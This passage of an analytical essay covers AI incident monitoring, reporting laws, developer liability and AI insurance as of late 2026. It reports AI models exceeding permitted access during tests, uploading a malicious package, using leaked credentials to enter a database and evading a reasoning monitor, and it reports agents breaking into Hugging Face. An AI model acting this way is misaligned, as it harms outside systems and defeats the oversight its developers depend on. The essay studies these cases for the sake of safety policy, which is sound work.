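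Critics dispute both the numbers and the conclusion. Heinrich's original records are lost, so nobody can check how he classified the accidents. The safety consultant Fred Manuele pointed to American insurance data from around 2000, in which small injury claims fell by about a third over several years and the largest claims by only 7%.

The conclusion holds only if small and large accidents have the same causes. Suppose a plant has 1,000 slips and falls a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone. It also overfills a tank twice a year, each time with a 1 in 20 chance of an explosion that kills 15 people. Halving the slips and falls would cut the plant's accidents by almost half but its expected deaths by only 0.3%.

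BP's refinery in Texas City had a similar problem. On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The refinery's injury rate the year before had been the lowest in its history. That rate mostly measured everyday accidents, so it was almost no guide to the risk of an explosion.

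The US Chemical Safety Board found eight earlier serious releases of flammable material from the same vent stack, and high liquid levels in the tower during most earlier startups. Nobody had investigated these warnings. Any of the releases might have killed people if a spark had ignited it, so they were much more informative than hundreds of sprained ankles. A monitoring programme should give most weight to near misses that could have become disasters with slightly worse luck.

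### Warnings in the 2026 incident reports

Incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 offer some evidence on whether such warnings exist for AI. In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the incident that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

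Anthropic had already reported milder forms of the same behaviour. Claude Mythos Preview had taken reckless steps to search for user credentials, and Claude Fable 5 had rationalised price-fixing in a business test. These resemble the earlier releases at Texas City more than the sprained ankles. But Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave conflicting evidence about whether the target was real.

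Hindsight makes the milder cases look more useful than they were at the time. To judge how well they predict serious incidents, an analyst would also need to count the similar cases that led to nothing worse.

The serious behaviour was also rare enough for a small test to miss. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, which involved six runs. That is about one run in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had a 4% chance of including one. Four of the six runs came from the same exercise and involved attacks on the same company, so the rate depends heavily on which exercises Anthropic ran.

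The first scan missed the fourth incident because the transcripts from that incident were not in the set it searched. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The 3/n bound would put the rate of further cases below one in 160 million if these transcripts were a random sample, but they came from many kinds of tests and training, and most of the models probably had no internet access.

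Automated reviewers can also miss the cases that matter most. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have caught two of the three main incidents. It would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A separate set of monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

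In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added cases such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around a fee to access data. Anthropic judged these much less severe, with minimal real-world impact. Companies should record near misses like these, though it is too early to know whether they predict anything.

OpenAI began regular disclosures on September 16 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the scheme, which is voluntary. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June. Two of the four latest cases were rated "critical", but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

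Most of these cases therefore happened before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but the public learned of them afterwards. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security practices. Whether OpenAI could have used the earlier cases to prevent the break-in depends on when it found them and whether they had the same causes. The count of 19 doesn't show either. It also depends partly on how hard the company looked, and public incident databases have the same bias.

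### Reporting thresholds in California and the EU

Companies choose what to disclose in voluntary reports, but California and the European Union require some reports by law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

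An incident qualifies if someone is killed or injured because a developer loses control of a model, or because a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are tampered with or stolen. It also qualifies if it alone causes catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that only specific types of catastrophe count, including those in which a model helps with weapons of mass destruction or commits crimes without meaningful human oversight.

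Under one category, developers must report a model that deceives them to escape their controls or monitoring, even if it causes no harm. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit decisions. The general-purpose rules already apply, and they require companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable models. A 2026 amendment delayed the high-risk rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The table compares SB 53 with the EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models, as they stand in December 2026. The EU deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed, described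 in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

| | California's SB 53 | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | Any death or injury from loss of control; otherwise mostly more than 50 people in one incident | A single death or serious harm to health |
| Harm to property | Over $1 billion in one incident of a listed type | Serious harm |
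| Cyberattack that injures nobody | Usually not covered | Covered if it is a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 5 days for a serious breach, 15 for most other serious harm |
| Who receives the report | State emergency office | EU AI Office and national authorities |

The Hugging Face break-in shows how high California's reporting threshold is. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that about 700 agents joined the attack, but the state said it did not meet the threshold. The break-in fits the European category of a serious cybersecurity breach more easily. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected. The reports the Commission had received evidently did not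 answer those questions.

Near misses can fall outside both systems. The Next Web gives the example of AI agents filling a dormant wiki with posts. This incident doesn't fit cleanly into any of the European categories, and SB 53 would cover it only if the agents had deceived their developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

SB 53 would also miss some very expensive failures. If an ordinary fault in an AI model caused an outage like CrowdStrike's, businesses could lose more than $5 billion and the law would not require a report, because lost revenue is not property damage and an ordinary malfunction is not one of the listed types of catastrophe.

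Neither law is designed to detect diffuse harm, such as a 1% rise in suicides among ChatGPT users. SB 53 would have no single incident to count. In the EU, each death could in principle be reportable, but nobody could tell which deaths the chatbot had caused.

Even the incidents companies report may be hard to analyse. SB 53 (text on CounselStack) requires each report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It does not require a measure of exposure, so the state could count incidents but not calculate a rate. The reports are also exempt from public records requests (CalMatters, 2025), and the state's anonymised annual summaries begin only in 2027.

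*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says California needs to make sure it gets enough information on serious incidents. OpenAI also asked the state to strengthen the law after the Hugging Face break-in, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

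Aviation offers a model for collecting reports of near misses. American pilots, air traffic controllers and others send roughly 100,000 confidential reports a year to a system run by NASA, and people who report promptly get some protection from penalties. A similar system for AI would attract many trivial reports, so its staff would need to pick out the incidents that could have ended in disaster. It would also need exposure data, some of which insurers might collect by monitoring their clients.

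A lower threshold would not help with diffuse harm, because no one sees an incident to report. A company could instead release a change to a random half of its users and compare the two halves, but it could miss a small effect. With 800 million users and a year of data, a 1% rise in suicides would mean about 370 extra deaths in one half, while chance alone typically produces a difference of about 270. A 10% rise would stand out, if the company could find out which of its users had died.

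## Liability for losses too large to pay

Monitoring can find failures, but a company also needs a reason to prevent them. Tort law, the part of civil law that lets people sue over harm that isn't a breach of contract, gives companies a reason by making whoever caused the harm pay for it. If a safety measure costs $1 million and prevents $5 million in expected harm, a company that pays for all the harm it causes will adopt it. A company that expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm won't, because the measure would save it just $500,000 in damages.

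Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, sees this as an advantage over regulation. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he argues that the government doesn't need to know which precautions work, because liability makes companies find out. But the incentive is right only if a company's expected payments roughly match the expected harm, and they fall far short for very small and very large harms.

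### Harms too small to sue over

If a chatbot's billing error costs a million users $100 each, the total harm is $100 million, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer to recover $100. If one victim in 10,000 sues and wins, the company pays $10,000 in total.

Law and economics scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell proposed that courts multiply damages to make up for victims who never sue. In this example each winner would receive $1 million for a $100 loss. Weil notes that courts have not followed their advice.

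A class action is a more practical remedy because it combines the million claims and exposes the company to the whole $100 million at once. Some laws also set statutory damages, a fixed sum or range per violation, so victims need not prove what they lost. The Anthropic copyright settlement involved both. Regulators can also fine a company without waiting for a victim to sue. But fines and statutory damages usually depend on the number of violations, which may be a poor measure of the harm.

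None of these remedies makes it easier to prove that a company caused a particular injury. American civil courts generally require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. In the earlier example of a 1% rise in suicides among ChatGPT users, the chance that the chatbot caused any particular death would be about 1 in 101. Families with only statistical evidence would all lose, and the company would pay nothing for about 740 deaths a year. To win on statistics alone, they would have to show that the chatbot had more than doubled the risk. Transcripts can be much stronger evidence, and the wrongful-death suits against OpenAI depend heavily on them.

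*Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2023) argues that AI developers have little incentive to prevent diffuse harms to society because they don't bear the cost.

### The limit set by a firm's assets

After a catastrophe, many victims would sue, but the company could not pay them in full. A company with $10 billion in assets and a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm creates $1 billion in expected harm. It can lose at most its assets, so its expected liability is 0.1% of $10 billion, or $10 million, which is 1% of the expected harm.

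A safety measure that halved the risk would be worth $500 million to society but only $5 million to the firm. A measure that reduced the damage from $1 trillion to $100 billion, without making the catastrophe less likely, would be worth $900 million to society but nothing to the firm, which would be bankrupt either way.

The leading AI developers are worth far more than $10 billion, so their owners have more to lose, which may make them more careful. But much of that value is profit that investors expect in the future, and a catastrophe could destroy it before any victim was compensated.

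Insurance increases the amount a defendant can pay, but coverage is also capped. Weil's understanding in 2024 was that liability policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. At $10 million per life, a value that American regulators use, this would cover about 1,000 deaths.

The limit on what a firm can pay matters more when losses have a heavier tail. If a firm can pay for losses up to 1,000 times the smallest one, and losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, it would bear about 98% of the expected harm it causes. At α = 1.1, it would bear only about 54%. If α is 1 or less, the firm's share depends on the largest possible loss and shrinks towards zero as that loss grows.

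### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil thinks most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which no court could make anyone pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes that when a smaller case reveals that risk, courts charge the company for it through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation to the victim.

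Weil would first make it easier for victims to win such cases. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to identify a reasonable precaution, other than not building the system, that would have prevented the injury. This is difficult when nobody knows how to make a system safe. Weil would instead apply strict liability, under which the company pays even if it was careful. He notes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the law already treats people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers this way.

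His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them become ill and sue. The harm is limited, but the developer could not have been sure beforehand that the system would do nothing worse.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives a formula for each victim's punitive damages:

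S = N · (Cₚ/Cₜ) · (Eₚ/Eₐ)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, as a reasonable developer should have estimated it when training or deploying the system. Cₚ is the victim's ordinary compensation, and Cₜ is the expected total for all victims. Eₚ is an elasticity, which measures how closely the victim's injury is linked to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, Eₚ is 1. If those precautions reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, Eₚ is 0.2. Eₐ is the average elasticity across all injuries.

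Suppose N is $1 billion, as in the example of the firm with $10 billion, and 200 patients each have injuries valued at $500,000, for a total of $100 million. The system deceived half of them, and their injuries have an elasticity of 1. A routine dosing error injured the others, with an elasticity of 0.2, so the average elasticity is 0.6. Each deceived patient would receive about $8.3 million in punitive damages, and each of the others about $1.7 million. These awards total $1 billion, the full expected harm from the catastrophe.

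This example assumes that the patients' injuries were certain to happen. If they had only a 10% chance of happening, the result depends heavily on how Cₜ is defined. Weil defines it as the expected compensation, but he also suggests that a jury could measure the harm that actually occurred. If Cₜ were based on actual harm, the awards would again total $1 billion, but the firm would owe them only one time in ten, so its expected payment would be $100 million. If Cₜ were based on expected harm, it would be $10 million and the awards would total $10 billion. The firm's expected payment would then be the correct $1 billion, but a single incident would take everything it owned.

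If the chance of the injuries were only 1%, the awards would have to total $100 billion, and the firm again could not pay them in full. The proposal therefore works best when the smaller incidents are fairly likely.

The same limit applies to Weil's example of a system with a one in a million chance of causing human extinction. N would be the $48 billion already calculated for a risk of that size, which is several times the largest insurance policies he describes.

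Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. American courts award them only for malicious or reckless conduct, and have no precedent for basing the amount on a disaster that did not happen. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and in the clinical trial example they are exactly ten times. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the necessary changes.

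A jury would also have to estimate N, and experts' estimates differ enormously. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, writing in Lawfare, consider tort law useful but would choose regulation if they had to pick one. Weil replies that regulators face a harder task, because they need to know both how large the risk is and what to do about it. This is a fair objection to detailed safety rules, but it is less convincing against simple requirements, such as incident reporting, that are worthwhile over a wide range of risk estimates.

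### Suppressing the warning signs

A more serious worry is that companies would prevent the small incidents without reducing the danger. In the clinical trial example, a developer might train its system to stop deceiving patients without changing whatever made it willing to deceive people.

The formula works fairly well when the developer prevents only some of the injuries. If the developer halves the patients' injuries but leaves N unchanged, ordinary compensation falls from $100 million to $50 million, while punitive damages still total $1 billion, divided among fewer or smaller claims. But if the developer prevents every injury, it pays nothing, even though the risk of catastrophe has not fallen.

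Weil acknowledges this problem in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the proposal. He replies that punitive damages should apply only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk, so he wants the formula to weight elasticity heavily.

The published formula doesn't achieve this by itself. It divides each victim's elasticity by the average, so elasticity changes how the victims share the money but not the total, which is N whether every elasticity is 1 or 0.01. Courts would need an additional rule to exclude weakly linked injuries, and the company would then pay nothing for any catastrophic risk with no closely linked injuries.

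Weil concedes that his framework would work poorly if developers expect few near misses. As a second safeguard, he would require developers to carry more insurance as their systems' dangerous capabilities increase. A developer that underestimated the risk would still have to persuade a more cautious insurer to cover it.

### The Price-Anderson Act

The United States has required insurance for a potentially catastrophic technology since 1957, when the Price-Anderson Act created a system for paying the public's claims after a nuclear accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025. Each plant site must have $500 million in private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. They pay this share only if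 such an accident happens.

An accident with $5 billion in claims would take the first $500 million from the insurer and about $47 million per reactor from the owners. The shared layer provides at most about $15 billion. A possible 5% surcharge and the private insurance bring the total to about $16.3 billion. Victims might have to wait for much of it, because owners can be made to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor per year (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Paying the maximum would take almost seven years.

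No accident has required payments from the shared layer. Three Mile Island led to the most claims, and insurers paid about $71 million. The insurers had money available by the time Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, and they advanced living expenses to evacuated families.

The Act has advantages as a model for AI. Operators must have insurance to run a plant, and the shared fund is much larger than the policy each site has to buy. The premium also gives a rough estimate of the risk. The average site pays about $1.5 million a year for $500 million in cover. If insurers expect to at least break even, they expect a full payout at each site at most once every 330 years or so.

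A proposal described by Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make leading AI companies cover the harm that a competitor caused but could not pay for. Each would pay in proportion to its own riskiness, which a regulator might estimate from its computing power and AI revenue. Companies would then have a reason to watch each other and to reduce their own share by becoming safer.

Shared payments could also weaken each company's incentive to prevent accidents. An operator with one reactor would pay only about 1% of the second layer after its own accident, the same as every other owner of one reactor. The operator would also lose an expensive plant, whereas an AI developer might be able to withdraw a faulty model and sell another. If only five AI companies shared a $15 billion fund equally, each could owe $3 billion, but the fund would cover just 1.5% of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

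### Is the cap a subsidy?

The Price-Anderson Act caps what US nuclear operators owe the public for an accident at about $16.3 billion. Congress would decide whether to provide more, and the Act does not specify where that money would come from. Critics call the cap a subsidy because victims or taxpayers bear the risk above it.

That risk could be most of the total. In the Pareto model of nuclear costs with α = 0.55 and a maximum loss ten times the cost of Fukushima, payments of up to $16.3 billion per accident would cover only about 21% of the expected cost. The comparison is rough because the model uses accidents from many countries and includes damage to the plants, which the Act does not cover.

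The cap is a subsidy for large utilities, which could pay far more than their maximum of about $166 million per reactor. Defenders can reply that bankruptcy would limit the payments even without a cap, which is a good argument for an operator whose only asset is a single plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission credits the cap with helping to encourage private investment in nuclear power. An AI law could require insurance and shared payments without copying the cap.

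### AI liability law in late 2026

The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". But the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. Few precedents settle whether the developer or the user is responsible, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

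Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill these gaps. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for hacking if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' abilities. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill includes civil and criminal liability. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The act would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care, which is close to Weil's strict liability. The older AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI, including claims over defective design and failure to warn, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

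Senators were also negotiating a broader bill in September. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that it could let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the government could also block unsafe models and that the bill would override state AI laws.

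| Measure | Status | Losses it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill from September 2025 | Injuries from defective products, one victim or group at a time |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Senate bill from autumn 2026 | Hacking damage, up to what the company can pay |
| CLAIM Act | House draft from October 2026 | Harm to third parties, up to what the developer can pay |
| Senate duty-of-care proposal | Under negotiation in September 2026 | Catastrophes, before they happen |
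| California's suit against OpenAI | Filed in November 2026 | Repeated violations and the risk of larger ones |

Strict liability would help victims who can't prove negligence, but it would not let them collect more than a company's assets are worth. A federal law that overrides state law could reduce liability, because most tort law comes from the states. Weil wants any federal safety law to state explicitly that it leaves tort claims intact. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November's elections and are preparing legislation on testing, consumer protection and liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

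California is using existing laws. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights shared by a whole community. He also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

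The suit resembles Weil's approach in that the known damage was limited. Hugging Face says the agents accessed five customer datasets, but much of Bonta's argument concerns the danger to critical infrastructure and the public.

But the penalties do not follow Weil's formula. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. The penalties would total $400,000 if each of 80 incidents were one violation, but $5 billion if a court found that OpenAI had misled a million customers and counted each customer as a violation.

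California also wants OpenAI to return improperly obtained money, give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices under a court order. The order could do the most to prevent a catastrophe, because its effect would not depend on how much OpenAI can pay. But a judge would have to decide which precautions to require, and Weil favours liability because it leaves that decision to the companies.

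## Insuring AI losses

Most companies pass some of their liability to an insurer, which can cover a loss cheaply if it pools that risk with many others. Suppose 100,000 customers each have a 1% chance a year of a $10,000 claim, and the claims are independent. The insurer will pay about $10 million a year, and in 19 years out of 20 the total will be within about 6% of that figure. Premiums slightly above $10 million and a small reserve are enough.

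Enormous losses, or losses that happen at the same time, do not average out like this. Insurers cap what they pay for them, transfer the risk of losses above a set amount to someone else, or refuse to cover them.

### Layers of the same losses

A policy's limit is the most the insurer will pay. The insurer can buy excess-of-loss reinsurance, in which a reinsurer pays the part of each loss between two agreed amounts. Different reinsurers can cover successive ranges, called layers.

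Suppose an insurer's customers have an average of 1,000 independent losses a year, and the loss sizes follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and a minimum of $100,000. The expected total is $300 million a year. The insurer pays the first $1 million of each loss, and three reinsurers cover the layers above that.

| Part of each loss | Payments | Average cost per year | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
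|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | 1,000 a year | $237 million | 4% |
| $1 million to $10 million | 32 a year | $43 million | 32% |
| $10 million to $100 million | 1 a year | $14 million | 180% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 1 every 32 years | $4 million | 1,000% |

The first insurer has a steady business. The top reinsurer covers the same customers but usually pays nothing for decades, then pays an average of $137 million for a single loss. After ten years, the first insurer has about 10,000 payments to learn from, while the top reinsurer has a 73% chance of having none. Any part of a loss above $1 billion falls on the customer, or on the victims if the customer can't pay.

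The top layer is also far more sensitive to the tail exponent, α. Lowering α from 1.5 to 1.1 would raise the first insurer's average cost by 29% and multiply the top reinsurer's by about 24.

How much each insurer pays depends on what the contract counts as one loss. Suppose a single software fault costs 5,000 customers $200,000 each. If each customer's loss counts separately, none reaches the $1 million above which reinsurers pay, so the first insurer pays the whole $1 billion. If the fault counts as one loss, the first insurer pays $1 million and the reinsurers pay the rest. Aggregation clauses in the contract define what counts as one loss, but courts often have to interpret them. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two.

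### When pooling fails

A reinsurer normally protects itself by holding small shares of the top layers of many unrelated risks, such as hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan. Whether this helps depends on the tail exponent of the losses.

Suppose ten insurers each hold one heavy-tailed risk and can survive a loss of up to x. If they share all losses equally, each bears a tenth of the total and fails only if the total exceeds 10x. By the single-big-jump principle, a total that large nearly always comes from a single loss above 10x. Such a loss is 10^(−α) times as likely as a loss above x, but any of the ten risks could produce it. Sharing therefore multiplies each insurer's chance of failure by about 10 × 10^(−α), or 10^(1 − α).

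At α = 1.5, sharing cuts the chance of failure to about a third. At α = 1 it makes no difference, and at α = 0.5 it makes failure about three times as likely. The estimate for nuclear accidents is 0.55, which is in the range where sharing makes failure more likely.

The economist Rustam Ibragimov had already proved a similar result for a family of distributions with α below 1. *The limits of diversification when losses may be large* (Ibragimov and Walden, 2007) shows that even when losses have a maximum, as real losses do, pooling can still increase the danger if that maximum is high enough for the number of risks in the pool. In the example with α = 0.5, suppose that any loss above 100x counts as 100x. Pooling then makes failure more likely for every pool of up to 100 risks, and about ten times as likely at 100. In a larger pool, no single loss can cause failure by itself, so pooling soon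 begins to help.

An insurer that can find only 20 such risks is better off with none, even if 1,000 would be safe to share, so a market may not form without help. In *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden use a model to show how insurers may decline to cover catastrophes or to join a reinsurance market even though the market as a whole has enough capacity. This can happen when losses are heavy-tailed and insurers have limited liability, and a central agency could help by coordinating the insurers.

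Sharing losses can also benefit each firm while harming everyone else. Suppose five insurers have $3 billion each and one of them suffers a $20 billion loss. Only that insurer fails if it bears the loss alone, but if all five share it equally, each owes $4 billion and they all fail. *Diversification disasters* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2011) finds that society is best off when firms share less than they would choose to, with a lower probability of mass collapse.

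A common cause defeats pooling even when no single claim is large. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, give a formula for a model failure that affects every policy and has probability q. Let A be the average payment per policy in a normal year and B the average in a year with the failure. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average payment falls towards

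q(1 − q)(B − A)²

and no further. In the earlier example of 10,000 firms with a rare shared fault, this floor accounts for nearly all of the standard deviation, so selling more policies would hardly reduce it. Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers need limits, reinsurance, exclusions or a public backstop for this kind of loss.

A limit on each policy solves the problem of a very heavy tail, because it caps every payment and so makes the mean payment finite. It protects the insurer much less against a common cause, which can trigger every policy at once.

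### Exclusions and new policies in 2026

Most insurance policies in force were written before insurers were thinking about AI agents. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that never mention AI, which insurers call silent coverage. Under silent coverage, the insurer takes on a risk without charging for it, and the customer can't be sure a claim will be paid. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policy wordings still don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over cyber, professional and third-party claims.

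Insurers have begun to remove the ambiguity by excluding AI. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions. They apply to commercial general liability, the basic cover businesses buy against claims for injury and property damage (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

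| Form | Cover it changes | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation, so either of the first two forms could exclude a claim like the Minnesota solar company's suit over false search results. The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. A simple image generator and an agent that moves money both fit this definition, although their risks are very different. Robodebt and the Boeing system would not fit it, because they followed fixed rules.

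Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that more and more insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use the forms. She expects them to adopt the exclusions soon, but an insurer that has filed a form hasn't necessarily changed anyone's policy. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions. According to Trout and colleagues, regulators have approved over 80% of such forms.

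Other insurers expressly cover AI losses. Some add this cover to an existing policy, often with a lower limit for AI losses. Others sell separate policies against invented answers, leaked data, copyright infringement and damage to reputation, with limits of up to $50 million. A $50 million payout would have covered about 3% of the Anthropic copyright settlement. Trout and colleagues say that the largest companies will need 10 to 100 times as much cover, and that the new policies are expensive and often narrow.

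Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of the insurance market. The company also disclosed that insurance had not fully covered the copyright settlement, and that it has given uncapped indemnities (promises to cover other parties' losses). A company that gives such a promise holds the top layer of losses itself. The warning is poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, because companies list unlikely dangers in these filings partly to protect themselves from shareholder suits. It is better evidence about insurance capacity, since it fits the low limits that insurers offer.

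### The dispute over exclusions

Critics say insurers are excluding too much AI risk. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes four policy interventions to build a strong AI insurance market. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, says a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026). His colleague Nick Studer argues that AI is often just a new part of an old risk, and that no one will be able to separate its contribution to a loss from the other causes. As a broker, Marsh has an interest in broad coverage.

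Insurers say they can't price the risk because AI changes too fast for past claims to be a good guide. Trout and colleagues, several of whom work for insurers, point out that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months.

Doyle also says there have been very few claims so far. That is reassuring about everyday losses but means little for the top layer, because a layer that pays once in 32 years would also have had few claims or none. Doyle says Marsh wants to better understand how AI risks accumulate.

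An insurer has good reason to exclude a failure that could hit thousands of its customers at once. But the standard forms exclude losses because generative AI caused them, including small, independent losses that an insurer could easily pool.

A narrower clause would exclude only losses that begin with a fault in the underlying model. Trout and colleagues recommend this for now, since three companies supply most of the models. But the clause is hard to apply because faults can be hard to trace. If a customer service agent gives harmful advice, the fault may lie in the base model, in the deploying company's instructions or in the documents the agent consulted. An investigator could run the same request on the bare model to see if the error recurs, but only if the company had kept detailed logs. Without them, the insurer and the company would argue over coverage when a claim is filed instead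 of when the contract is written.

Better data might also let insurers price the lower layers. Xu and colleagues calculate expected losses from a log of each action an agent takes and the value of what it could damage. In their simulated portfolio, a single price for everyone differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task, while their method's price differed by $569. The researchers generated the losses using their own rules, so real claims would be a much harder test. They also acknowledge that the method doesn't address losses with a common cause.

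Evidence that missing insurance slows the use of AI is thin. In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 firms, with a language model making the firms' decisions. After 300 simulated days, 84% of firms used AI in the version with insurance and 75% in the version without. An average of 1.3 firms went bankrupt with insurance, compared with 4.3 without. The result depends partly on a design in which an uninsured loss makes a firm remember AI as more dangerous and a paid claim weakens that memory. The researchers ran each version only three times.

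Trout and colleagues estimate that poor insurance could cost the United States about $200 billion in output over a decade. They lowered the country's score on an International Monetary Fund index of AI readiness from 0.79 to 0.71 and scaled down the expected gains from AI to match. They assumed that insurance could move the score by that much, so the figure illustrates the claim but does not test it. Business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, but this was before the standard exclusions took effect, so it does not show what would happen if insurers used them widely.

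### Covering losses above $50 billion

Trout and colleagues have the most detailed plan for the top layers. Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and maintains a safety standard for AI agents. The company would gain from a larger AI insurance market. Some co-authors do not endorse every claim.

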